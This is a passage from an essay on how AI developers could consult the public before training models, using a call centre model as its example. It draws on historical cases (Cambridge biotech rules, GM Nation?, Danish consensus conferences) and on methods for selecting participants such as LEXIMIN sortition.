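The board also had a definite question to answer, whether P3 research in Cambridge might harm public health. Park and Thacher, critics of the research, admired how lay people had cross-examined experts but regretted that the board had not investigated who would gain from genetic engineering and what companies would use it for. A broader question might have taken much longer to answer. Still, the call centre panel would miss the main issue if its organiser let it discuss only safety.

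Even this consultation began after some decisions had been made. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the same city, already had a P3 laboratory, and the federal government issued its guidelines for the research on the day of the first hearing. Residents could influence how the research was done in their own city, but not whether the science would exist.

The rules hindered some research. Scheffler quotes the MIT virologist David Baltimore complaining that the city had forbidden work that federal rules allowed, and Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready. But when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge to nearby cities with no rules, because the dispute in Cambridge was already over. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville and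 gave up after about 200 residents came to question its plans. Scheffler concludes that companies came to value settled rules, even strict ones.

Cambridge Day (2026) reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. The rules are only part of the reason, since these companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But the case suggests that early public control doesn't have to drive an industry away.

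### GM Nation?

Britain consulted its public on genetically modified crops at a much later stage. Shops had sold GM tomato paste since the mid-1990s, and shipments of GM soya had alarmed many people by the end of the decade. The government had to decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. In July 2002 it announced a public debate, a scientific review and an economic review. The public phase of the debate opened on 3 June 2003, according to Hansard (2003), the record of Parliament, and lasted about six weeks.

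The organisers held six regional events and encouraged local groups to run their own. The journalist Michael McCarthy put the total at 675 meetings. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports about 37,000 feedback forms. It also describes ten small discussion groups, which met twice over two weeks and excluded people already involved in the issue.

Just over half of participants in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. The small groups were less certain and preferred delay to a ban. Over two weeks, they became more convinced of the medical benefits and more worried about the risks. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, a survey of 1,363 people soon afterwards, 36% were against GM food, 13% were in favour and 39% were neither. By 2003 many people held strong opinions, and they were the ones who came to the meetings.

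Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden, who helped to evaluate the debate, criticised its timing. According to the nanotechnology blog Soft Machines, they thought it took place when commercial planting was imminent and attitudes had already polarised. In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to let farmers grow one variety of GM maize under certain conditions, but the company that owned the variety withdrew it within weeks.

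The debate had other faults, which the Gunning principles help to separate. The government had not formally decided, so the proposals were arguably still formative, although some participants believed that ministers had made up their minds. The debate more clearly failed to allow adequate time. One of the organisers told the Open University that they had fought for a longer timetable and a doubled budget, and Hansard records a three-month extension. People also lacked information. The Ecologist's *Debate, What Debate?* warned that the scientific and economic reviews would probably appear too late for the public to use them. Nobody had agreed how the results would affect policy, either.

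Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the official but independent evaluators of GM Nation?, attributed its flaws to shortages of time and money, political pressure, and the organisers' lack of expertise in designing such a debate. Because the debate had so many faults, we cannot tell how much damage its late timing did on its own. An earlier debate with the same budget and no link to policy might have disappointed people just as much.

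### Nanotechnology: early, but vague

After GM Nation?, British organisers tried consulting people much earlier in a technology's development. In 2005, a university centre in Newcastle brought together 25 people in West Yorkshire for NanoJury UK. Some were drawn at random from the electoral roll and others came from community organisations. Greenpeace UK and a materials scientist at Cambridge University had proposed the idea, and the *Guardian* was the media partner.

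The jury ran for 12 weeks. For the first six, the jurors discussed a subject they had chosen, the exclusion of young people, and helped find the witnesses. For the last six, the organisers chose the witnesses and the subject, which was nanotechnology. Singh, who worked on the project as a researcher, found in *The UK Nanojury as ‘upstream’ public engagement* that the jurors were much more passive in the second half. In September 2005 the trade ministry promised to respond to their provisional recommendations "in the short term", but Singh was still waiting when the article went to press.

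In *Democratic technologies*, Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday (2007) reviewed six British dialogues on nanotechnology. They found that the dialogues gave scientists a chance to think about the wider effects of their work and opened research funding decisions to scrutiny. But organisers had trouble connecting the dialogues to any actual decision. In the foreword, the physicist Richard Jones added that the subject's uncertain nature sometimes made the discussions hard to focus. People did not agree on what counted as nanotechnology.

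The jurors could have considered how to spend a research budget, since they could hardly judge products that nobody had designed. One of the review's main recommendations was that public money for nanotechnology should go first to work with a wider social benefit, such as new medicines. A research council could have put that question to a jury before awarding its next round of grants, then replied with the list of projects it funded. In *Opening up nanotechnology dialogue with the publics*, Pidgeon and Rogers-Hayden (2007) conclude from the NanoJury, much as Wilsdon and Willis did from GM crops, that early engagement needs different questions from later engagement.

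A panel could do much more with a question about a specific decision than with "What do you think about advanced AI?" A developer could ask, "Next January we plan to train a model that can replace most phone staff. Should we do this, train one that helps them instead, or do neither?"

### Working backwards from the first day of training

Suppose the developer wants to start pretraining on 3 January 2028, and its chip supplier will accept a cheap cancellation until 1 September 2027. A lay panel that meets on three weekends might need this timetable:

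| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February and March 2027 | The developer appoints an independent organiser and they agree on the question |
| April and May | The organiser invites people, selects the panel, prepares the briefing and finds witnesses |
| June and July | The panel meets three times and writes its report |
| August | The directors consider the report, decide and publish their reasons |
| 1 September | The chip order becomes binding |
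| 3 January 2028 | Pretraining starts |

The relevant deadline is 1 September, when the developer commits itself to the chips. The work takes seven months, so it has to start eleven months before pretraining. A developer that counted seven months back from the start of pretraining in January would begin in June and receive the report around the beginning of December, three months after the commitment.

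While the panel meets, the data team can collect uncontroversial material. It should leave the call centre recordings alone until the directors have replied, because a team that has spent six months cleaning them will be reluctant to throw them away.

Seven months is realistic for a first attempt, since Cambridge needed seven and a half from the first hearing to the ordinance. But the timetable has no slack, and the organisers of GM Nation? needed three extra months. A careful developer would start the previous autumn or pay its supplier for a later cancellation date. Once it has an organiser under contract and a pool of volunteers, it could probably run a later consultation in about three months.

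### Once per model or once per threshold

In 2026 the leading developers released major models a few months apart. If a developer releases a model every three months and holds a seven-month consultation on each, it will have two or three panels running at any time. By the time a panel reports, the developer will have released two more models, and the witnesses' demonstrations will be out of date. Even three-month consultations would run back to back.

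A developer could consult the public only before each new pretraining run. This would require fewer panels than consulting before every release, since some releases don't need a new run, but it would miss models that gain important skills after pretraining.

The alternative is to consult once per capability threshold, a level of ability that would change what the model can do to people. For the call centre model, a threshold might be resolving 80% of a standard set of test calls without human help. The developer names the level in advance and asks a panel whether a model should ever be trained to reach it, and on what conditions. Several developers already publish thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

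The developer then has to start the consultation early enough to finish before models reach the threshold. Suppose its best current model resolves 50% of the calls and the score rises by 10 percentage points every three months. At that rate, the score will reach the 80% threshold in nine months, so a seven-month consultation must begin within two months, when the score is about 57%. If progress is twice as fast, models will reach 80% in four and a half months, before the panel has reported. The developer would then have to hold back training until the panel finished, and it should promise this in advance.

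This method has several weaknesses. The developer will usually write and mark the test, and it has an interest in finding that a new model scores just below the threshold. An outside evaluator could do the marking. Nobody can set thresholds for skills that nobody has thought of, so the developer also needs a rule for reopening the question when a model shows an unexpected skill. People's answers can also change. Those who accepted the replacement of phone staff in 2027, when other jobs were plentiful, might refuse it in 2029, so an approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 18 months.

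Thresholds are still the better choice for a company that releases models every few months. A panel can consider a threshold before the developer has planned any particular model, so there is more time and fewer orders are at stake. One approval can cover several models that meet its conditions. Models that raise a different kind of question, such as the use of call recordings, would still need their own consultation.

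Cambridge regulated its laboratories in much this way. The 1977 ordinance allowed experiments up to a certain level of hazard and banned those above it, so the city did not need to convene a new citizens' board for each experiment. Then Biogen arrived with plans for industrial production. Academic laboratories generally grew bacteria in volumes below 10 litres, and even a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much. The city reconvened the board, whose members found that some of the neighbourhood's sewers were leaky wooden pipes more than 100 years old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste and accepted health monitoring and fees. It refused to reapply for its permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council settled for a single approval followed by an annual inspection.

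## Working out who is affected and selecting participants

Once a developer has settled the consultation's question and dates, it has to decide whom to invite. Political philosophers call a version of this the boundary problem. A group can't settle by vote who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote. Philosophers have proposed two main principles for deciding who belongs, and both give odd results when applied to an AI model.

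### Affected or subjected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and reports that many theorists now apply it to companies as well as governments. The principle is appealing in the call centre case because it covers phone agents in every country.

It is difficult to list the people the principle covers. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) starts from the fact that a decision's effects depend on which option wins. If the developer builds the call centre model, phone staff lose work, and if it builds nothing, callers keep waiting on hold. Nobody can say which group the decision will affect until the developer has made it, so the fair course is to include everyone whom any option could affect. But the developer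 could also spend the same money on a model for designing medicines, which would affect patients, or on something else. Goodin concludes that ideally almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading it draws none. Lagerspetz also thinks that including unaffected people does harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, and a million others may vote on it too. Goodin argues that the million have nothing at stake, so they will vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that real people vote on prejudices and on trivial or mistaken interests. Even random votes would not cancel out completely. A million of them would typically leave one side about 1,000 ahead, so a united group of 1,000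 affected people would still lose roughly one time in six.

The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to the people whom a decision binds, as a law binds the residents of a country. The reasoning, as Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, is that someone who can force you to obey may come to dominate you, and a vote gives you some protection. Even this principle may include more people than it seems to, since states now pass laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to foreigners anywhere, though Miller doubts that such remote threats count as subjection.

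The all-subjected principle is too narrow for a private developer. The developer can give orders to its own staff and set terms for its users, but it cannot command a phone agent at another company. The principle therefore gives the agent no claim on the developer, only a claim to vote on the laws of the agent's own country.

Miller's solution is to separate three things that people might demand. Usually they can demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case through a consultation, and in fewer cases still they should help to decide. Applicants for a job have a lot at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which rejected suitors have no say in whom someone marries, even if the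 decision affects them deeply.

Most of the objections to Goodin concern votes. A developer that wants advice can use the all-affected principle to decide whom to hear without giving everyone in the world a vote. But it still can't hear everyone equally. Fung and Gray describe a version of the principle that gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, much as a school's parent–teacher association admits its own parents and teachers but not the whole town. Under this version, a phone agent who may lose a job has a much stronger claim to a place in the consultation than someone who calls a helpline twice a year.

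### Seven groups to consider

Where people lived used to be a fair guide to whether a decision affected them. In an essay in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Goodin argues that territorial electorates made sense when people dealt mostly with their neighbours, but make less sense now. The developer of a model for worldwide use has to identify affected groups by what could happen to them rather than by where they live.

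| Group | What they have at stake in the call centre case | How to hear them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Supervisors and agents would work with the model every day | Sample from the staff lists of customer companies |
| Non-users | Callers would reach a machine, whether they wanted to or not | Lottery of the general population |
| Workers whose jobs may change | Wages, hours and the value of their skills | Sample through employers and unions |
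| People whose data the model uses | Control over recordings of their voices and over what they have written | Sample where the developer has names, otherwise use a spokesperson |
| Neighbours of data centres | Noise, water, and the price and supply of power | Lottery of nearby addresses |
| People abroad | Jobs in countries that run call centres for others | Lotteries in a few countries, spokespeople for the rest |
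| Future people | The job market and the risks they inherit | Spokesperson only |

An organiser can sample a group if its members are listed and can answer for themselves. Lists are often incomplete. An employer may leave out staff it expects to complain, and a union's list omits non-members, so the organiser should use both. The developer can trace the people in its call recordings, but nobody has a list of everyone whose writing ended up in a collection of web pages. The developer could invite a writers' association and a privacy group to give evidence for them.

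Non-users are easy to overlook because the plan isn't about them. Fung and Gray describe a case in Botswana, where the Gates Foundation contributed about $100 million to AIDS treatment. Deaths from AIDS fell sharply, but infant and maternal deaths rose. Some critics think the better-paid AIDS work drew doctors and nurses away from ordinary care. If they are right, consulting only AIDS patients would have missed the mothers left with fewer nurses. For the call centre model, the overlooked group might be older customers whose bank closes its branches because the model can now handle the calls.

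Neighbours and people abroad cannot always rely on their own governments to speak for them. The political theorist Terry Macdonald, whose work Fung and Gray summarise, argues that governments often answer more to mining companies than to the people who live near the mines, and that residents should therefore take part directly in regulating the companies. A government competing for a data centre may have the same conflict of interest. Consulting people abroad costs more because each country needs its own lottery, translators and witnesses. The developer could begin with the two or three countries where it expects the most job losses.

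Future people can't take part, so somebody has to stand in for them. In the volume that Bowman edited, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius suggests "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of people not yet born. Lagerspetz points out that this isn't participation, because the unborn cannot choose or dismiss their representatives, though it may still lead to better decisions. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people several generations away. If so, the all affected principle doesn't cover them. For a decision about call centres, the nearer future matters more. The people who will look for their first job in 2035 are at school now, and an organiser can ask the older ones.

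### From 10,000 letters to one panel

Organisers of mini-publics usually invite thousands of people at random and then draw the panel from those who accept. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) reports that organisers in Germany choose whom to invite by drawing towns first and then residents within them. The volunteers, known as the pool, fill in a short form about themselves so that the organisers can apply quotas in the final lottery. For a panel of 40, one quota might require between 19 and 21 women.

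The quotas are necessary because the pool of volunteers rarely matches the country's population. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports typical response rates of 2–5%, and graduates are among those more likely to accept an invitation. If an organiser has 400 volunteers for a panel of 100, the average chance of selection is 25%. But if 240 of the volunteers are graduates and the quota allows only 35, each graduate has about a 15% chance and everyone else about 41%. Some inequality of this kind is unavoidable if the panel is to be representative.

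With six or seven sets of quotas at once, volunteers' chances of selection can become extremely unequal. Older selection programs picked members one at a time, each time avoiding people who seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a panel that met the quotas, but they did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Volunteers with several over-represented characteristics had almost no chance. Flanigan and colleagues found that, in the typical case, such people would have had to volunteer over 100 times as often as the average person to make up for this, which is impossible when the average rate is 2–5%.

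The researchers' algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. For example, a panel of two might have to include one graduate and one non-graduate, chosen from a pool of three graduates and one non-graduate. The non-graduate is certain of a place. A poorly designed program might give one graduate a 90% chance and the other two 5% each, whereas LEXIMIN gives each graduate a one-in-three chance.

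Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest way to divide the chances of selection among them. It then searches for the panel that would improve fairness the most, adds it, and recalculates. When no other panel would help, it stops, and a random draw picks one panel from the final set.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older program on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be selected had at most a 0.03% chance under the older program and a 2.6% chance under LEXIMIN. Across the ten panels, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of the average. Organisations including the Danish Board of Technology have adopted LEXIMIN.

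The final draw can take place in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers prepared 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew three digits to choose one. A volunteer who was on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of being selected was 4.7%. A developer that people distrust should do the same, because it would otherwise have trouble proving that it hadn't picked the panel itself.

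LEXIMIN distributes the chances of selection fairly among people who volunteered, but it doesn't correct for those who ignored the invitation. An organiser can partly correct for this by setting quotas on opinion. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel in Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. For the call centre panel, the form could ask whether AI is developing too fast, and the organiser could set quotas so that the panel's answers match those in a good national survey.

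### What quotas fix

Without quotas, a small panel will often miss a small group. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and the organiser draws *n* people at random, the chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 5% of the population and a panel of 15, this is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of absence, panel of 15 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 |
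|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 67% | 37% |
| 5% | 46% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |

A randomly selected panel of 100 almost always includes someone from a group that makes up 5% of the population, but it has about a 12% chance of including two or fewer, when five would be proportionate. These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, so groups that tend to refuse are more likely to be absent.

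A quota of at least one call centre worker guarantees that the panel includes one, provided that one volunteers. But each added quota makes it harder to find a panel that satisfies them all, so the organiser can set quotas for only a handful of characteristics. Quotas also usually apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel can meet its quotas for women and for call centre workers without including a woman who works in a call centre.

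*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) addresses how many places groups without a quota should get on average. It proposes making the draw as random as the quotas permit, so every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how bodies that appoint one panel after another can, over time, give a place to a group too small to have one on every panel. This would suit a developer that convenes a new panel for each capability threshold. If the first panel has no deaf callers, the organiser can reserve a place for one on the second.

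### Members who don't turn up

Months can pass between the lottery and the first meeting, and some members drop out. Assos and colleagues gathered records from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates than others. The researchers suspect causes such as illness, cancelled childcare and last-minute work. Call centre agents, who often can't swap a shift at short notice, would face a similar risk of dropping out.

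Organisers usually choose some alternates in advance to replace panel members who drop out. Some select an entire second panel, while others add extra people from groups they expect to be short of. Assos and colleagues instead estimate each member's chance of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate many sets of dropouts, and choose the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. When the estimates were right, a set of alternates half the size of the panel restored the quotas as well as having the whole pool on standby. The method did less well on the actual dropouts from three American assemblies, where no method was best in all three and the estimates were poor in two.

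Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, found two further problems with this method. It does not aim to give volunteers equal chances, and often guarantees some of them a place. It also assumes that members drop out independently, although bad weather or an email caught in spam filters can affect many at once. Their own method chooses the initial panel to withstand dropouts, and lets the organiser set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for each volunteer. In their tests, preparing for much worse dropouts than estimated tended to give worse results than preparing too little. An organiser with no past data can still pay for childcare and lost shifts, and ring every member the week before.

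### Present but outvoted

A call centre worker on a panel of 15 needs seven allies to win a vote. Miller warns against assuming that a new group's presence will change the outcome in its favour. The majority may carry on as before, or harden its position when challenged. In the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, the political theorist Anna Stilz makes the related objection that minorities such as the Navajo in the United States may lack the votes to protect themselves.

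A small group can still influence the others if it knows something they don't. One agent who describes what happens when a suicidal caller reaches the wrong department may sway them more than ten votes would. But this puts a heavy burden on one person, who may be shy or may have liked the job less than most. The organiser can help by reserving at least two or three places for workers, letting them choose some of the witnesses, and including any dissent in the final report.

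### Open calls for comment

An open call for comments is cheaper than a lottery and excludes nobody on purpose, but the participants select themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three government consultations on AI. Australia's received 510 submissions, a US consultation on models with openly available weights received 326, and Colombia's received 73.

Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened and gave people just over a week to reply. Academics sent more than half of the responses. The final version came out six days after the deadline with the same structure and content as the draft. The American agency asked 52 detailed sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Individuals sent 74% of the comments, but the agency had done little to reach people who didn't already follow the subject. Australia tried hardest. It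 allowed eight weeks for replies, held a virtual town hall and several roundtables, and published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments had really changed its policies in response.

They also criticise the low numbers, since Australia received about one submission for every 50,000 people. This is the weaker part of their case, because a citizens' assembly of 100 is smaller still and nobody expects it to be larger. Its members are chosen by a lottery with quotas, which gives some reason to think they resemble everyone else. Adding another 5,000 volunteers to an open call would not make the respondents more representative. In GM Nation?, too, the open meetings drew people with firmer views than those in the small groups the organisers recruited.

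An open call is useful for collecting facts and arguments, but it is a poor way to measure how common an opinion is because the participants choose themselves. A former call centre manager might write in to explain how companies game their complaint figures, which a random panel would be unlikely to know. The developer could therefore run an open call before the panel meets and give the members a summary of the arguments, leaving out how many people made each one. For online samples, which some AI developers have used, it also matters whether the organiser chose the participants or they chose themselves.

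### One mixed panel or a separate one for workers

Lagerspetz's example of 1,000 affected people and a million others suggests that a heavily affected minority should sometimes meet on its own. A randomly selected general panel would include too few of them. If call centre workers are 1% of adults, the panel would need 1,000 members to include about ten. A separate panel of 20 workers costs much less, and its members don't have to spend the first day explaining what a shift is like. They can also disagree among themselves, which is difficult for a lone worker whom everyone treats as speaking for the whole trade. For example, a supervisor and a new recruit may want quite different things from the model.

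The case against separate panels is that people with a large stake can be poor judges of the whole question. Miller notes that employees of companies bidding for a government contract have a great deal to gain or lose, but should have no part in awarding it. A panel of only workers might reject a model that would spare millions of callers a long wait, without meeting any of those callers. The general panel could approve the same model without meeting anyone who would lose a job. The developer would also have two reports and could quote whichever it preferred.

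The organiser could instead hold one panel of 40 and reserve ten places for workers. The workers and the other members would then have to answer each other. But the panel would no longer resemble the country, so a vote of 22 to 18 would be hard to interpret. The organiser would have to publish the workers' votes separately from everyone else's.

For the call centre model, the organiser would do better to hold a workers' panel first and a general panel afterwards. The workers would write their own report and choose three members to present it. The general panel would question these three, reply to each recommendation in writing, and then reach its own view. The organiser should publish both reports in full, and the directors should have to explain why if they follow one report over the other. Whether the workers' refusal should be enough to stop the project is a question of consent.

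A separate panel makes sense only for people who stand to lose a lot, are too few to have much influence in a general panel, and are easy enough to find. Callers don't meet the second condition, because almost everyone rings a helpline sometimes. Phone agents in the Philippines meet all three, and their panel should be held there, in the languages they use at work. Each extra panel takes perhaps a month, and the schedule has no spare time, so the organiser should start recruiting workers in March, as soon as the question is fixed.

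## Using a small lay panel: the Danish consensus conference

After choosing the participants, an organiser needs to prepare them to question engineers and write a useful report together. The Danish Board of Technology's consensus conference does this with a panel of about 15.

The idea came from American medicine, where experts met from 1977 at "consensus development conferences" to assess medical treatments. Hendriks (2005) explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* that the Danes radically changed the method by putting lay citizens at the centre.

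### From the topic to the report

The Board chose most of its topics through a yearly call for suggestions from organisations and individuals. Sometimes a member of parliament or a committee asked for a conference directly. The Board looked for current controversies that depended on expert knowledge and had clear limits. *Local steps in an international career* (Seifert, 2006) lists 23 Danish conferences up to 2003, on subjects from infertility and electronic identity cards to the future of fishing. "The future of AI" would be too broad for this method. A model that answers helplines would suit it better, because a panel can tell what belongs to the subject.

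An oversight committee then supervised the project. It approved the briefing material, drew up a list of possible experts and helped to select the panel and the facilitator. *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes a version in which the committee had six to eight professionals from different fields. Some committees also included interest groups. This gave the groups a chance to bias the process, but Hendriks found that it could also make them feel responsible for its success. For the call centre panel, a union and an association of call centre firms could each have a seat.

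The Board advertised for members in newspapers. Sclove writes in an essay for the Context Institute that volunteers sent a letter about their background and their reasons for applying. The Board picked about 15 who roughly reflected the population and had no significant knowledge of the topic or special interest in it. Newspaper adverts attract people who already like taking part in such events, and some later organisers preferred random invitations. In Austria in 2003, organisers wrote to 4,000 people, received 105 applications and chose 12 members.

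The panel met for two preparatory weekends. Members read a background paper, often by a science journalist, and got to know one another and the subject. They then wrote the questions the conference would address and chose experts from the committee's list. At the first British conference, in 1994, the panel arrived at seven questions, according to Times Higher Education.

The conference lasted about four days. For the first two, the experts answered the panel's questions before an audience and the press. The members withdrew from time to time to discuss what they had heard and prepare further questions. A facilitator helped them work together, and in some conferences a separate chair made the experts keep to the rules and answer what they had been asked. The members then wrote their report and presented it in public to decision-makers. In some conferences, the experts could reply first, and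 the panel could then revise its text.

The members gave up eight days over about three months. Hendriks put the cost of one conference at between $70,000 and $200,000 in 2005, depending on travel and accommodation. Part of this pays for a professional facilitator and a hall big enough for the public and the media, according to Involve's *Consensus conference*. Even the higher figure is only 0.1 per cent of a $200 million training budget.

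Preparation takes longer than the meetings. Sclove reported that the Danes needed about six months to organise a conference, but Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, reported that the Board usually considered about 12 months necessary. The call centre panel's seven-month timetable is therefore tight.

### What parliament did with the reports

Danish members of parliament were not required to follow a panel's advice, or even to consider it. For *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed them by post and interviewed some in depth to find out whether they took notice of the conferences. Joss also commissioned a representative poll on whether the public knew of the conferences. The paper concluded that participation should help elected bodies assess technology without replacing their judgement, and that it was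 more likely to be effective where it could draw on a strong and articulate civil society.

Joss's methods could not show whether politicians who remembered a report would have voted the same way without it. Other researchers looked for changes in policy. Hendriks found that some conferences led parliament to draft or amend a law, while others had little or no direct effect. The Board's regular contact with parliamentary committees helped the conferences influence policy.

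Sclove credited a 1992 conference on genetically engineered animals with influencing later legislation. Its panel had said that engineering new pets was "entirely unacceptable" but that engineering animals to develop a cancer treatment was ethical. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices.

Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, were much less impressed. They quoted the sociologist Anthony Giddens's claim that the conferences directly influenced parliamentary decisions, and replied that it is very hard to find recommendations that went straight into policy. Both accounts can be partly right, because a report can influence a debate without its recommendations becoming law. But panels and politicians read the same newspapers, so they could reach similar conclusions independently. With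 23 conferences to choose from, supporters could find several that parliament seemed to follow even if the panels had no influence.

Horst and Irwin also thought that direct influence on policy was too narrow a test of the conferences. They traced them to a Danish tradition associated with the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, who believed that ordinary people understood the life of the community better than scholars did. In that tradition, a lay panel could speak for the common good, and holding one expressed what kind of country Denmark wanted to be. A multinational developer can't count on such a tradition.

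### Gene technology in 1987

The first consensus conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, parliament decided not to fund gene technology in animals under a research programme. If the conference caused that decision, a lay panel kept public money out of a line of research before the work started, which is very close to what early consultation on AI is meant to make possible.

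The order and timing of events both fit. Marris and Joly point out that gene technology was still at an early stage in 1987 and that many choices about it remained partly open. But they add that campaign groups had started a public debate before the conference. Parliament was also already cautious. In the summer of 1986 it had passed a law that banned releasing genetically engineered organisms into the environment unless the environment minister approved a special case, as The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* reported.

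The law weakens the claim that the conference made the difference, but does not refute it. Members of parliament who had just restricted the release of engineered organisms might well have declined to fund engineered animals anyway. But the law covered the release of organisms, while the later decision concerned research funding, so something else must explain why parliament singled out animals. Showing that the conference made the difference would require evidence of how members intended to vote before they heard from the panel. Without that evidence, the fairest conclusion is that the conference may have helped a sceptical parliament settle a particular point.

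The Danish researcher Jesper Lassen, whom Seifert quotes, suggested instead that public assessment in Denmark perhaps worked more "to secure a peaceful introduction of the new biotechnologies" than to shape them. A developer might find that attractive, but people who join a panel to influence a decision would have reason to feel used.

### The end of the state-funded Board

The method declined long before the government abolished the Board that ran it. When Horst and Irwin wrote their article, the Board had not held a consensus conference since 2005 and had no plans for another. The 2005 conference had been part of a European project with outside funding. The Board's budget had shrunk over the previous ten years, and it believed politicians were paying less attention to its work.

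The Board had nearly closed in 2002. In a New Year's speech, the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" that he said stifled free public debate. Three weeks later, the government published a list of committees it planned to abolish, including the Board. The Board had spent 15 years helping lay people question experts, but the government apparently counted specialists in public debate as experts too.

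The Board survived that attempt, but according to Participedia the government dissolved it in 2011. A non-profit foundation took over its work on 20 June 2012. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment offices, outside clients fund the foundation, which expected a turnover of about €1.2 million in 2012. The table attributes part of the trouble to the left-right split in Danish politics, which had reduced demand for independent assessments. Parliament had been asking for far fewer hearings.

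The Danish public did little to save the Board of Technology, which existed to give it a voice. In *On the weakness of strong ties*, Horst (2014) suggests that this may have been an unintended consequence of the Board's success in establishing itself as an institution. This is plausible, because the Board's closest ties were to parliament, and only about 15 people at a time sat on a panel, so most Danes had never dealt with it. When its political support weakened, it had few other people to turn to. A panel that depends on one company's budget and goodwill would be even easier to abolish.

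### France and Austria borrow the method

By the time Hendriks wrote, organisers had held at least 50 consensus conferences in 16 countries, but there was little evidence that those outside Denmark had much effect on policy. Many had no link to parliament because museums, universities, foundations and campaign groups ran them. Others were held after the decision had been made or the media had lost interest. Ten of the 19 held outside Denmark by the end of 1999 were about genetically modified food or crops, and these were usually held after a public row had broken out. Marris and Joly conclude that governments were using the method to get out of existing controversies.

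France is their main example. In November 1997 the government announced a public debate on genetically modified crops, and in the same press release it said it would let farmers grow a genetically modified maize. Environmental groups called the debate a way to win acceptance for a decision the government had already made. A parliamentary office organised the conference in six months. It ended in June 1998, during the football World Cup in France.

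The French organisers followed the Danish rules closely but changed three things, all of which gave them more control. They kept interest groups off the steering committee, held no hearing for them, and had a marketing agency recruit the panel because they feared that campaigners would answer a newspaper advert. The organisers wanted to keep the panel free of manipulation, but several environmental groups took the changes as proof that the organisers wanted to exclude them, and refused to take part.

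The panel itself did well. Its members interrupted their teachers and made experts return to points they had avoided. After hearing 27 experts, the panel drafted its report in 20 hours. It accepted genetically modified crops on conditions, including clear labelling, new liability rules and a ban on one type of marker gene. Some members wanted a moratorium until the conditions were met.

The member of parliament in charge finished a separate report six days later, supporting most of the panel's recommendations. In July the government announced policies much like those of the previous November. It rejected the ban on marker genes in favour of judging each case separately, and it never replied to the panel. Civil servants nevertheless told Marris and Joly that the citizens had backed the government's position. The two researchers think the conference did strengthen a fairly new policy that some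 people in government still resisted. It also drew new groups into the debate during the months everyone spent waiting for the result.

Austria's 2003 conference on genetic data had even less effect. A government advisory council on research sponsored it as one of 40 projects in a campaign to improve the image of science. A public relations agency organised it, partly to gain experience in what looked like a promising market. The agency and its partners considered nuclear energy, traffic and stem cell research as topics but rejected them all because they were too controversial.

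The 12 members worked conscientiously and agreed on recommendations about counselling, data protection and genetic tests. Their report went to the speaker of parliament, who promised to pass it on. Seifert found that parliament never mentioned the report. The only relevant law up for amendment was on reproductive medicine, and the organisers and the panel had left out the subjects that might have affected it. Newspapers had nothing to report because nothing depended on the outcome.

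A developer could easily repeat the Austrian mistake. Its communications department might ask a panel how AI can improve customer service, receive 12 sensible recommendations and hold a press conference, while its directors order chips for a model that will replace the staff.

### Pressure to agree

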